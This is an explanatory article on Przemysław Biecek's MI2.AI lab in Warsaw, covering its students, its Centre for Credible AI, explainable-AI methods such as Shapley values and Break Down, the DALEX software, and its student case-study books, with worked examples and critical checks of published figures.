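# Przemysław Biecek's MI2.AI lab: its students, software, teaching and influence on explainable AI in Europe

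## The Warsaw group and the kind of explanation it promotes

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of machine learning that studies how to show people what a model's predictions depend on. A model is a program that has learned from data to turn inputs, such as a flat's size and district, into a prediction, such as its price. Many models combine thousands or millions of learned numbers to make a prediction, so no one can follow the calculation by reading it. MI2.AI, a research group in Warsaw, develops methods and software for examining such models and teaches students to use them.

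The statistician Przemysław Biecek founded and leads the group, formerly called MI2 DataLab. He has dated its start to both 2016, on *The Team*, the group's membership page, and 2017, in his biography on the publishing site Leanpub. In *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, Biecek writes that the group's members come mostly from the mathematics and computer science departments of Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw, and that he is a full professor at both universities.

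Biecek studied software engineering and mathematical statistics in Wrocław, and has done research and development for companies including Samsung, IBM and Disney. He also spends a lot of time teaching the public about data. He set up the SmarterPoland foundation for this purpose, started a series of comics about mathematics and computing, and wrote an online course that more than 10,000 people took. Baran reported in *Prof. dr hab. inż. Przemysław Biecek i prof. dr hab. Agnieszka Szuster-Ciesielska* that the Foundation for Polish Science, a large Polish research funder, gave Biecek its Grabski distinction for this work on 16 November 2026.

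### Students and doctorates

Most of MI2.AI's members are students. *The Team* lists 21 current members, including eight doctoral students and eight bachelor's or master's students. It also lists 29 alumni, 16 of them with only a bachelor's degree. The page is somewhat out of date, and some of these alumni have probably gone on to further degrees, but the numbers suggest that the group relies heavily on undergraduates.

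The students Alicja Gosiewska, Hubert Baniecki and Mateusz Krzyziński appear repeatedly in the lab's software and research. Gosiewska is now an alumna. An undated profile on AIhub, a site for news about AI research, lists her as a doctoral student in computer science at Warsaw University of Technology, working on explanations for tabular and sequential data. She published a paper on credit scoring with Biecek and two others in 2022. Biecek's list of completed doctorates does not include her.

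Baniecki earned his bachelor's degree in data science at Warsaw University of Technology in 2021 and his master's in 2022, then moved to the University of Warsaw for a doctorate. He works on evaluating explanations and on attacks that make them misleading. Biecek expected him to defend his thesis in 2026, and he was still a doctoral student on 7 October, according to the Nauka w Polsce news report *Badacze sztucznej inteligencji laureatami 22. edycji Nagrody im. Witolda Lipskiego* (2026). The report covers his winning one of that year's two main Lipski Awards, a leading Polish prize in computer science. By then he had also done research stays at Meta in New York and at LMU Munich.

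Krzyziński studied data science at Warsaw University of Technology and holds a master's degree. He works on explaining survival models, which predict, for each point in time, the probability that an event such as death has not yet happened.

Six of the group's current and former senior members have completed doctorates: Tomasz Stanisławek in 2021, Barbara Rychalska in 2023, and Katarzyna Woźnica, Katarzyna Kobylińska, Krzysztof Kotlarz and Weronika Hryniewska-Guzik in 2025. Kobylińska and Hryniewska-Guzik wrote their theses on explanation, both with medical applications. Woźnica wrote on trustworthy automated data science, Rychalska on an interpretable recommender system, Stanisławek on extracting information from documents, and Kotlarz on livestock genomes. Biecek and Mariusz Adamek, a professor at the Medical University of Silesia, supervised Kobylińska, according to the University of Warsaw's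 notice of her defence on 31 March 2025.

### The Centre for Credible AI

Since 2025 much of this work has had a second, better-funded base in the Centre for Credible AI at Warsaw University of Technology. The centre began operating on 1 June 2025, with Biecek as director, and formally opened on 7 October. Its budget for 2025–2029 is PLN 29,971,105, which the centre says comes entirely from European Union funds. The Foundation for Polish Science awarded the money in a competition in which three projects shared nearly PLN 90 million.

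The Centre's budget pays for four research groups with about 20 researchers in total, and Biecek planned to lead only one of the groups. According to Warsaw University of Technology's grant announcement, *PLN 30 million for the Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at WUT*, his group is responsible for the technical analysis of AI models. The physicist Janusz Hołyst was to head a second group, which uses techniques from the study of complex systems. Katarzyna Budzyńska's group would study the human side of AI safety, and Dariusz Plewczyński's would work on models in bioinformatics. The Centre still overlaps heavily with MI2.AI. Baniecki belongs to both, and Biecek listed MI2.AI as his affiliation on a 2024 paper and the Centre on its 2025 successor.

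The Centre's strategic partner is the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, where Wojciech Samek heads the AI department. In the Foundation for Polish Science's *Centre for Credible AI* (2025), Biecek says he wants the Centre to become "the European benchmark" for explainable, credible and transparent AI within five years. It is too early to say much about its progress. By February 2026 the Centre had reported presentations by two researchers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a paper written with a laboratory in Sydney and accepted at another major conference, ICLR, and a method for auditing models that predict lung cancer risk. Any active laboratory might report similar work. It would be better evidence of progress if companies and regulators elsewhere in Europe adopted the standards for auditing AI models that the Centre plans to write.

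### Explaining a model from the outside

The methods that MI2.AI teaches are easiest to see on a toy case. Suppose that a model predicts the price of a flat from its size and its district, and that there are only four kinds of flat, all equally common. The predictions, in thousands of złoty, are these:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Outskirts | 400 | 500 |
| Centre | 600 | 900 |

Anyone can read this model. With fifty variables, it would have far too many combinations to print and would be a black-box model, meaning one that is too complex to read directly or that its owner keeps hidden. A model-agnostic explanation uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The analyst changes something about the flat, runs the model again and compares the two predictions. This works the same way whether the model is a neural network or a thousand decision trees.

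A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as the 900 predicted for the large flat in the centre, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over the whole dataset.

The simplest local explanation is the ceteris paribus ("other things equal") profile, a curve showing how one prediction changes when one variable varies and the others stay fixed. If the flat is in the centre, changing its size from small to large raises the prediction from 600 to 900. On the outskirts, the same change adds only 100. The effect of size on the prediction therefore depends on the district, which is called an interaction. In a talk at the Polish statistics congress, Chlebus (2024) described these profiles as what-if analysis for a single observation and credited them to work that Goldstein and colleagues published in 2015, so the basic idea is slightly older than the Warsaw group.

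A profile does not show how much of the 900 is due to size and how much to district. The average prediction over all four kinds of flat is 600, which leaves 300 to divide between the two. If the analyst fixes size first, the average prediction rises to 700, so size gets 100. Fixing district as well raises it to 900, so district gets 200. If the analyst fixes district first, the average rises to 750, so district gets 150 and size gets the other 150. The results differ because size and district interact, and neither result is wrong.

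The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, settles this by averaging over all the orders. Size gets (100 + 150) / 2 = 125 and district gets (200 + 150) / 2 = 175, which again add up to 300. In general, with p variables, the value for variable i is

φ(i) = (1 / p!) × the sum, over all p! orders, of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of variables that come before i in the order, and v(S) is the average prediction once the variables in S have the values of the flat in question. Ten variables already have 3,628,800 orders, so software has to use shortcuts or take a sample. SHAP is the best-known way of computing these values for models. The lab's own Break Down method uses a single order.

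Permutation importance is a global measure of how much a model's performance falls when the analyst shuffles the values of one variable. If the four predictions are exactly right, the mean error starts at zero. Shuffling the sizes at random gives half the flats, on average, the wrong size and raises the mean error to 100. Shuffling the districts instead raises it to 150, so this model depends more on district than on size.

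All these methods describe the model, which may not resemble the housing market. If the model has learned something false about the centre of Warsaw, its profiles and Shapley values will reproduce the mistake, which is why they are useful to someone checking the model.

### What the explanations are for

Biecek treats such checks as part of responsible machine learning, the lab's term for testing models' explanations, fairness, stability and reproducibility while building them. "Machine learning and artificial intelligence are atomic energy," he writes in his Leanpub biography, meaning that they are useful but can fail through discrimination, hidden artefacts or model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data diverges from the training data. In an interview with Maciej Chojnowski, he said of AI that "the people who develop it must be responsible for their work."

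In that interview, from Baniecki's student days, Biecek too used the price of a flat as his example, and he had two audiences in mind. A developer who sees that the model undervalues certain flats needs to know why in order to correct it. A seller wants to know whether new windows would raise the price. Biecek hoped to have tools for both, though he doubted that any one tool could explain every black-box model. He was also wary of explanations meant to reassure, since a system built to raise people's trust could do so without working well.

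By 2024 Biecek was giving the developer priority. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) divides explainable AI into two cultures. BLUE XAI serves the people a model affects, such as patients and bank customers, and focuses on trust, ethics and legal rights. RED XAI serves those who build and audit models, and uses explanations to find faults, fix them and learn from models that work well. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. Biecek and Samek say RED XAI has had too little attention.

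Their case includes a list of five fallacies. They deny that models divide neatly into interpretable ones and black boxes, since even a linear model becomes hard to analyse with ten or more parameters. They also deny that a single best method exists, because different methods answer slightly different questions. They reject the idea that there is always one "true" explanation to compare a method's output with. If an explanation for a tumour prediction highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, the explanation may be bad, or it may accurately describe a bad model. The other two fallacies are that explanations exist to increase users' trust and that every new method needs a user study.

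Biecek and Samek have only thin evidence that RED XAI is neglected. It consists mainly of highly cited review papers from about one year, and they admit that companies may keep good debugging methods secret, so there may be more of this work than the published literature shows. Their argument about purpose is stronger, and it gives them an answer to Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to explanations that justify a model to its users, and that any model, simple or complex, needs testing. This seems right, but it does not show that anyone should choose a complex model when a simple one predicts equally well.

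*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) turns the RED programme into a proposal for a discipline. In model science, they write, the analyst studies a fixed model using varying data, whereas in data science the analyst fits many models to a fixed dataset. The discipline has four parts: verification (does the model work?), explanation (how does it work?), control (how should it work?) and interface (how do people interact with it?). The paper presents a framework and surveys other people's results, but reports no new experiments.

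Biecek and Samek's most concrete proposal is a scale for how severely a model has been tested. Level 0 means no test. Level 1 tests the model on its own training data, and level 2 on a random portion of the data that the developers held back. Level 3 uses data from another period, region or device, which for the flat-price model might mean next year's sales. At level 4 an adversary looks for failures without seeing inside the model, like a driver who tries different answers on an insurance form to lower the premium. At level 5 the adversary has access to the model itself. Biecek and Samek think that few models are tested at the higher levels.

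Explanation matters here because a model can pass the lower levels for a bad reason. In one of their examples, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that often appeared on the horse photographs. Test photographs from the same source would carry the same tag, so the accuracy score would still be high, but an explanation that marks the important parts of the image would show that the model relied on the tag. They also cite work in which Baniecki and Biecek altered inputs to a supposedly interpretable classifier so that it "explained" a picture of a bird with examples of cars. This supports their point that simple-looking models need testing too, although the misleading explanation was produced by deliberate manipulation.

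In the interfaces section of their 2024 paper, Biecek and Samek cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often misread the output of interpretability tools and became overconfident in the model. This is a problem for the paper because RED XAI is meant for technically skilled readers like these. Its methods probably need to be tested with developers, though perhaps not with patients or bank customers.

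## DALEX: open software for explaining any model

DALEX is a free software package that gives developers most of the explanations described above through one small set of commands. Biecek released it in February 2018 for R, a programming language popular with statisticians, and members of MI2.AI later wrote a version for Python, the most common language for machine learning. It deals with the different formats in which machine-learning libraries return predictions. One library gives a single probability for each person, while another gives a table with a column for each outcome. Without a common format, an analyst has to write new code for every type of model, and comparing two models becomes tedious.

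### One wrapper for every model

In the design Biecek (2018) described in *DALEX*, the analyst first combines a model, some data and a prediction function into an "explainer" object. The prediction function takes rows of data and returns one number for each. After that, the software only passes rows to this function and uses the numbers it returns, so anyone can add a new type of model by writing a prediction function for it.

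In Python, an analysis of the flat-price model would start like this:

```
import dalex as dx
explainer = dx.Explainer(model, X, y)
explainer.predict_parts(flat).plot()
explainer.model_parts().plot()
```

Here X holds the sizes and districts of the flats, and y their real prices. The command `predict_parts` explains the prediction for one flat, and `model_parts` ranks the variables over the whole dataset. The other main commands follow the same pattern, and each returns a table of numbers that the analyst can plot.

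| Question | Python command | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the model? | `model_performance` | Error scores |
| Which variables matter overall? | `model_parts` | Permutation importance |
| How does the average prediction change with one variable? | `model_profile` | Partial dependence profile |
| What produced this prediction? | `predict_parts` | Break Down or Shapley values |
| What if this case were different? | `predict_profile` | Ceteris paribus profile |
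| Does the model treat groups differently? | `model_fairness` | Fairness check |

A partial dependence profile is the average of the ceteris paribus profiles for all the cases in the dataset. For the four flats, it rises from 500 for small ones to 700 for large ones. This average hides that size adds 100 on the outskirts and 300 in the centre, so both kinds of profile are worth looking at.

Biecek's own example shows why he wanted to put several models on the same chart. He compared a linear model of apartment prices with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The two had the same mean squared error. However, the random forest was closer for most apartments, while a tenth of its errors were larger than the linear model's largest error. The random forest had also captured a curved relationship between construction year and price, which the linear model had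 missed. The error score alone would have given an analyst no reason to prefer either model and no idea how to improve them.

The Python version was written by Biecek and four people who gave student email addresses, Hubert Baniecki, Wojciech Kretowicz, Piotr Piątyszek and Jakub Wiśniewski. Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2020) say in *dalex* that they wrote the package from scratch, using what they had learned from the R version. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published their paper in 2021, according to ecosyste.ms' *dependent packages* page. They added an interactive dashboard for comparing models and the fairness check, which compares a model's errors across groups. The check can show, for example, whether a model wrongly predicts a positive outcome more often for young men than for older women.

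Alicja Gosiewska built a companion R package, auditor, which focuses on a model's errors by analysing residuals, the differences between the real values and the predictions. In *auditor*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) motivate the package with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have almost the same summary statistics and fitted line but look completely different when plotted. The package accepts DALEX's explainer objects and offers 18 types of chart and 12 scores, many adapted from checks statisticians already used for linear models.

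The reference text for these methods is *Explanatory Model Analysis*, a 2021 book by Biecek and Burzykowski. It describes them in detail, with code, and the *dalex* page on PyPI refers users to it for the reasoning behind the package.

### The boy on the Titanic

Break Down gives one prediction as a sum of contributions, and the flat-price example has already shown that these can depend on the order of the variables. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give a case in which even the sign changes. They trained a random forest to predict whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic, using age, sex and ticket class. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the model predicted a 0.964 chance of survival. The average prediction was about 0.41, so an explanation has to account for a difference of about 56 percentage points. Here are two ways of doing it:

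| Order | Sex | Class | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19.0 | −6.6 | +81.2 | +55.6 |
| Sex, age, class | −19.0 | +48.0 | +26.6 | +55.6 |

A reader would conclude from the first explanation that a second-class ticket slightly hurt the boy's chances, and from the second that it helped him a great deal.

With every passenger's sex set to male, the model's average prediction is about 22%. Moving all the passengers to second class lowers it to 15%, because most of them are adults and the model predicts poor odds of survival for men in second class. Changing everyone's age to two then raises it to 96%. If the analyst changes the age first, the average only reaches 48%, because many of the passengers have third-class tickets. Moving them to second class then adds the other 48 points.

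In the notation used for Shapley values earlier, the Break Down contribution of variable i, after the analyst has fixed the variables in a set J, is

Δ(i | J) = v(J and i) − v(J)

where v is the average prediction with the listed variables fixed. In an additive model, where each variable has the same effect whatever the values of the others, this difference is the same for every J and the order does not matter. Gosiewska and Biecek prove that the Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all possible orders. For the boy, SHAP gave +41 points for age, +24 for class and −9 for sex. These numbers no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of order, but the +24 for class is an average that includes both −7 and +48, and someone who sees only the average cannot tell.

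Gosiewska and Biecek also tried LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to predictions for similar cases. Its signs were the opposite of SHAP's for all three variables. They take this as further evidence that such explanations are inconsistent, but the difference may have a more mundane cause.

The LIME figures would make sense if they described the chance of death, since being male would then raise the boy's risk and his age would lower it.

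Gosiewska and Biecek's remedy is iBreakDown, a version of Break Down that can report two variables together. It measures the interaction between variables i and j as

I(i, j) = v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(nothing fixed)

For the large flat in the centre, this is 900 − 700 − 750 + 600 = 50. The method works as follows:

1. Calculate the effect of fixing each variable on its own.
2. Calculate the interaction for each pair.
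3. Sort the single effects and interactions by size, ignoring the sign.
4. Go down the list, adding each variable or pair to the explanation unless it contains a variable already used.
5. Calculate the contributions in that order.

Checking the 45 pairs among ten variables takes far less work than going through every order. For the boy on the Titanic, iBreakDown reports age and class as a pair contributing +53.5 points, so the reader no longer has to decide whether second class was good or bad for him.

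The order still matters. The contributions must add up to 55.6, which leaves about +2 points for sex, compared with −19 when sex came first. The model evidently gives small children in second class a very good chance whether they are boys or girls, so sex also interacts with the other two variables. iBreakDown can also miss an interaction. In the flat-price example, size and district have separate effects of 100 and 150, both larger than their interaction of 50, so the method would list them separately without showing the interaction.

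Gosiewska and Biecek offer another check, in which the software repeats Break Down with the variables in many random orders (100 in their example) and plots the spread of each variable's contributions. A wide spread suggests that the variable interacts with others.

### How common are interactions?

To find out how often this matters, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. On each dataset, they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting models, which build trees one after another so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The boosting models used trees of depth one, two or three. A tree of depth one splits on a single variable, so adding such trees up gives an additive model. They explained 50 cases for each model and dataset, which gave 5,600 explanations.

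Gosiewska and Biecek write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions. Their own tables, in the version dated 11 May 2020, give about half that figure:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, depth 1 | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
| Boosting, depth 2 | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |
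| All models | 2,036 of 5,600 | 36% |

It is not clear where the 71% comes from. At least one explanation contained an interaction in 82 of the 112 combinations of model and dataset, but that is 73%. The paper's conclusion that iBreakDown found interactions in most explanations is wrong on its own data, except for random forests, where it is barely true. The warning about additive explanations still holds, but less strongly. Among the three non-additive types of model, 44% of explanations contained an interaction, and iBreakDown leaves out smaller interactions.

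The depth-one models are supposed to have no interactions, yet 205 of their explanations contained them, including 192 from just four datasets. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data, but that doesn't seem to fit their algorithm. If the software sets a variable to the same value in every row, as the description suggests, the four terms in the interaction formula cancel exactly in an additive model, however correlated the data are.

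Another possible cause is the scale of the predictions. Boosting models for yes-or-no outcomes usually add up their trees in log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. Two changes that each add 3 to the log-odds can raise a prediction from 2% to 27% and then to 88%. The second change looks more than twice as large in probability, although the model only added the two. If this happened here, it may also explain some of the interactions in the other models.

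### Do several explanations help?

Because any single explanation has limits, the lab uses several in sequence. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) set out formal rules for which explanation can usefully follow which. They demonstrate the rules on a model that valued the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million. A breakdown of the prediction shows that age is the only variable lowering it. The natural next step is a ceteris paribus profile for age, in which his predicted value varies more than threefold. A histogram then shows that few players in the data are as old as he is, so the model may be unreliable for him. Finally, a partial dependence profile shows that predicted value also falls with age for players in general. The R package modelStudio puts these charts on one interactive page.

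Baniecki and colleagues tested the idea on people with some training in data science, the kind of readers whom Kaur and colleagues had found to be overconfident. They used records of 390 patients at a Polish hospital to train a random forest that predicted which COVID-19 patients would develop acute kidney injury. Thirty participants then judged whether the model was right about each of 12 patients. It was wrong about six. The participants saw three screens for each patient and could change their answer each time:

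| Explanations on screen | Correct answers | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Break Down | 52.2% | 23.1% |
| The same, plus a ceteris paribus profile | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus Shapley values and a second profile | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Accuracy improved between the first and last screens by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.002 in one test and 0.004 in another). Most of the gain came with the first ceteris paribus profile. Part of it came from a drop in "I don't know" answers, which counted as wrong, from 12.8% to 5.2%. Among those who gave a verdict, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%.

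The study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much the extra explanations contributed. Participants might have done better on a third look at the same patient anyway. Baniecki and colleagues had also chosen the 12 patients on whom three experts, looking at the full set of explanations, agreed most, which probably favoured the last screen. More than half of those who completed the questionnaire were third-year students. Participants answered a fixed series of screens, so the study did not test the interactive part of the method.

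The results for individual patients are less encouraging than the averages. For one patient, only 6.7% of participants were right on the first screen. The second screen didn't change this, but the share of "definitely" answers rose from 20% to 43%. For another, accuracy rose from 10% to 53%, then fell to 33% when more charts appeared. Of the 21 participants who commented on possible problems, 15 mentioned the mental effort of dealing with so many explanations. A second explanation seems worth having, but the case for a third and fourth is weak.

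### Rivals and users

DALEX has competition in both languages. In R, its closest rival is iml, which appeared on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, two weeks after DALEX. Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared 27 R packages, including several of their own, and acknowledged the conflict of interest. DALEX, together with its extension DALEXtra, was the only one to cover all six types of explanation in their classification. They also timed three packages on data about 2,207 people aboard the Titanic. The times are in seconds:

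| Task | DALEX | flashlight | iml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4.59 | 5.64 | 8.86 |
| Partial dependence profile | 2.99 | 3.18 | 11.28 |
| Ceteris paribus profile | 0.05 | 0.03 | 10.02 |
| Shapley values | 10.23 | 7.11 | 0.33 |

DALEX was about 30 times slower than iml at estimating Shapley values, the best-known of the four methods, partly because it averages over many rows of data for each order of the variables, while iml uses one row per variable. Maksymiuk and colleagues say this makes DALEX's results more stable for the same number of orders. The comparison of ceteris paribus profiles is unfair to iml, because iml calculated a curve for every person and DALEX for only one. These timings are several years old, and in July 2025 DALEX gained functions for Kernel SHAP, another way of estimating Shapley values.

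People still use and maintain DALEX. R Observatory's *DALEX* page, with data from 19 October 2026, lists 108,900 CRAN downloads in the past year and 6,300 in the past 30 days. Eighteen other R packages require DALEX, though some, such as DALEXtra, are the lab's own. On the code-sharing site GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like, DALEX had 1,489 stars, up from 1,436 a year earlier. The *dalex* page on pepy.tech lists 1,338,687 total downloads of the Python version from PyPI, the main archive of Python packages, and 37,267 in 30 days. The page is undated but must be from 2026, as it lists a version released that January.

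The Python package shap had 7.5 million downloads in a month in 2025, according to ClickHouse's *shap* page, about 200 times the monthly figure for dalex. The gap was already wide in March 2021, when Maksymiuk and colleagues counted 12,083 GitHub stars for shap, 796 for DALEX and 389 for iml. On CRAN, iml then had 126,471 downloads and DALEX had 99,688. Shap and dalex are not always alternatives, since users can run shap's calculations from within dalex.

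Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. One person may install a package many times, and automated software tests often reinstall it on every run. Sites that keep copies of the whole archive also add to the raw totals, according to PyPI Stats. In the latest quarter shown on pepy.tech, 27% of dalex downloads were of version 1.5.0, which is more than three years old. Automated systems set to install a fixed version could easily produce this pattern. Adding up the figures for the lab's R packages would also count some users more than once, because installing DALEX also installs iBreakDown (Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki, 2026, *DALEX*).

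These download totals also aren't broken down by country or purpose, so they don't show how much of DALEX's use is in Europe. Nor do they show whether anyone changed a model because of what they found with it.

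## XAI Stories: students learn explanation by writing a book

*XAI Stories* (2020) shows more about how people use explanation tools than download counts can. It is a free online collection of case studies from the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology, written by student teams in the 2019/2020 Interpretable Machine Learning course. Biecek explains in his introduction that many papers argued for explainable AI or proposed new methods, but there were few examples of explanations that had improved a business. He wanted case studies that would show what the methods could and could not do.

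Each team had two mentors from the consulting firm McKinsey, a consultant and a data scientist, and wrote one chapter. Each chapter sets out a prediction problem, describes one or more models and then examines them. Biecek writes in the *Acknowledgements* that students from a third university, SGH Warsaw School of Economics, also took part and that the teams worked remotely because of the pandemic. The teams kept their text and code in a shared public GitHub repository. The cases used public datasets, so the book offers realistic exercises but doesn't quite fill the gap Biecek described.

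The idea for XAI Stories came from a statistics seminar at LMU Munich. Christoph Molnar, who helped run the seminar in summer 2019, writes that students normally summarised a scientific paper, and the supervisors graded the summaries and put them away in a drawer. That term, the students instead wrote a book together and reviewed each other's chapters. The Warsaw course adopted the format and used the Munich repository as the starting point for its own.

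The Munich students, however, each investigated a weakness of the explanation methods, while the Warsaw students applied the methods to a practical problem. The LMU Munich book warns that explanations may mislead when variables are strongly correlated or when the model does not capture causal relationships, and both problems appear in the Warsaw chapters.

Two more editions followed, both from the University of Warsaw and the University of Łódź. *XAI Stories 2.0* (2021) covers retail, with McKinsey and the company Shumee as partners. *XAI Stories 3.0* (2022) covers retail banking, with McKinsey and the Polish bank mBank. Biecek writes in a foreword that students presented some of the earlier results at industry conferences. The 2022 foreword still has "TODO" where the descriptions of McKinsey and the Łódź department should be, so the project may have been losing momentum by then.

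### Hotel bookings

In *Story Hotel Booking*, Domitrz and Seweryn used data on 119,390 bookings from two Portuguese hotels, and 37% of the bookings were cancelled. They trained a gradient boosting model with 499 trees to predict cancellations, and a single decision tree for comparison.

For one booking, the boosting model gave a 0.998 probability of cancellation and the tree gave 0.994. The customer had reserved a room for two adults 321 days ahead and had cancelled once before. Break Down and LIME showed that the boosting model relied on variables that the tree also used. Ceteris paribus profiles showed that the predicted probability would have been lower without the earlier cancellation, or if the customer had booked closer to the date. This is a reasonable check that the boosting model was not behaving strangely in this case.

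The students then explained the customer's behaviour. They write that someone who books later has firmer plans, and they suggest that the cancellation was caused by a family event, an accident or, because the booking was for two, a break-up. The data contain nothing about these reasons. A profile shows what the model would predict for a different booking. People who book a year ahead may differ from other guests in ways the hotel never recorded, so refusing early bookings might not reduce cancellations.

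The students seem to have made a more serious mistake about deposits. They report, as an intuitive finding, that people with refundable deposits cancel more often. But *Hotel booking demand datasets* (Antonio, de Almeida and Nunes, 2018), the paper that released the data, lists only 162 bookings with refundable deposits and 14,587 with non-refundable ones. Deposit type was one of the model's five most important variables, and 162 bookings are far too few to account for that. The students probably misread their chart, and the model had learned that people with "non-refundable" deposits were likely to cancel.

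The labels are also misleading. Antonio and colleagues used "non-refundable" when the customer had paid at least the full price and "refundable" when they had paid part of it. The variable therefore records how much people had paid, which may have little to do with whether they could get the money back.

With a second model, Domitrz and Seweryn wanted to predict which guests would return. Only about 3% of the bookings came from repeat guests, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 97% of the time. A better measure here is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen repeat guest than to a randomly chosen other guest, with ties counting as half:

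AUC = P(repeat guest scores higher) + ½ × P(equal scores)

Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The boosting model reached 0.967, and a decision tree with at most four levels reached 0.94. Out of every thousand such pairs, the tree would put about 27 more in the wrong order than the boosting model. The students still found the tree hard to read and thought the charts explaining the complex model were easier to follow. One of these charts showed a curved profile for the number of days between booking and arrival, which may be why a linear model had done badly. A developer could add a curved term to the linear model to see whether it catches up.

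The explanations also pointed to a flaw that the students accepted. LIME showed that an early version of the model depended heavily on how many previous bookings the guest had kept or cancelled. Without the number of kept bookings, the best AUC was only 0.9, so the students left both variables in. But Antonio and colleagues define a repeat guest as someone who already had a customer profile when they made the booking, and they count previous bookings from the same profile. A guest with a kept booking is therefore a repeat guest almost by definition. The AUC of 0.967 mostly measures how well the model recognises old customers, whom the hotel could look up. It does not measure how well the model predicts whether a new guest will come back.

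### Lung surgery

In *Story Lungs*, Bartczak and Partyka studied patients who had undergone surgery to remove lung tumours. The data recorded whether each patient was alive in December 2016, so the students converted every date to the number of years before that month. No model did better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables to get the log-odds of survival and converts them into a probability.

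For one patient, the model predicted a 43% chance of survival. SHAP showed that her advanced cancer stage lowered the prediction and the time since her surgery raised it. Ceteris paribus profiles showed that the prediction would have been higher if she had been younger or her cancer less advanced. The students hoped such charts could show patients what affected their chances.

Over the whole dataset, time since surgery was the most important variable, ahead of cancer stage and date of birth. Much of this is probably because survival was measured at a fixed date. A patient who had surgery in November 2016 only had to live a few more weeks to count as a survivor, while one who had it in December 2010 had to live six years. The students noted when preparing the data that a longer gap meant "more time patient has to die", but they did not return to this when they interpreted the results.

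The 43% is therefore the estimated chance that this patient would be alive in December 2016. It isn't her chance of living five years after the operation, which is the kind of figure a patient would want. An analyst could estimate this roughly by entering five years as the time since surgery, but survival models handle time more directly.

The dates caused another problem, and this time the explanations helped. Bartczak and Partyka noticed that date of birth and age shared their importance because they carry much the same information. When they removed one of the two, its influence passed to the other. If "age" means age at surgery, as they say at one point, the overlap is exact:

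years since birth = age at surgery + years since surgery

Suppose each extra year of age at surgery lowers the log-odds of survival by 0.04. The model can give age a weight of −0.04, or it can give −0.02 to age and −0.02 to years since birth, and raise the weight for years since surgery by 0.02 to compensate. Both versions make the same predictions, but in the second, shuffling the ages reduces the model's performance less, so age looks less important. The profiles also become hard to interpret, because a patient's date of birth cannot change while the date of surgery and age at surgery stay the same. A smaller set of variables predicted survival equally well, so the students were right to remove the duplicates.

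Their conclusion is less convincing. They write that the explanations agreed with biological intuition, which "builds up trust in the model". Almost any model of these patients would predict worse survival for older people with advanced cancer, even with an outcome as poorly defined as this one. The variable at the top of the ranking had little to do with biology. Years of smoking hardly mattered, which goes against intuition. The students explained this by saying that everyone in the data was already ill enough to need surgery, which may well be true. Still, intuition isn't much of a test if the model passes whether or not the results agree with it. The hotel students' finding about refundable deposits also sounded right, and it was probably wrong. Good predictions for patients at another hospital would have been a better reason to trust the model.

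Students elsewhere have similar difficulties. *Explainability in machine learning* (*Frontiers in Education*, 2025) reports that students in an explainable AI course found evaluating the explanations the hardest part. It recommends more structured exercises in interpreting them.

### A comic about COVID-19

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning* (Biecek, Kozak and Zawada, 2022) uses a comic to teach the whole process of building a model. Beta, who loves mathematics, and Bit, a programmer, have to rank people by their risk of dying from COVID-19 so that those at highest risk can get vaccines first, while a robot called DALEX keeps demanding explanations.

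The comic has 52 pages and follows a real project, according to Biecek, in *Backstage*. In 2020 his team worked with the research group MOCOS to model deaths from COVID-19, then put the model online, where it attracted media attention in Poland and Germany. The comic uses artificial data that imitate the patterns in the real patient records. Its story goes roughly like this:

1. Define the problem and choose a suitable measure. Beta and Bit need a ranking, so they use AUC.
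2. Make a first model from published statistics. They take a table of death rates by age from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and multiply a baseline risk of 0.003% by the figure for each age group. A 25-year-old gets 15 × 0.003% = 0.045%, and someone of 85 gets 7,900 × 0.003% = 23.7%.
3. Explore the patient data and remove variables that no one would know in time.
4. Train a decision tree, then a random forest, then a forest with better settings.
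5. Compare the models on new data, and examine them with permutation importance, profiles, Break Down and Shapley values.
6. Release the final model for people to use.

Beta and Bit train their models on data from spring 2020 and test them on data from that summer, which is a harder test than holding back a random part of the spring data. The CDC table, which uses only age, has an AUC of 0.907. The final forest reaches 0.945, according to *Step 5. Hyperparameter Optimisation*, a chapter of the online edition. The other variables and the more complex model therefore add fairly little.

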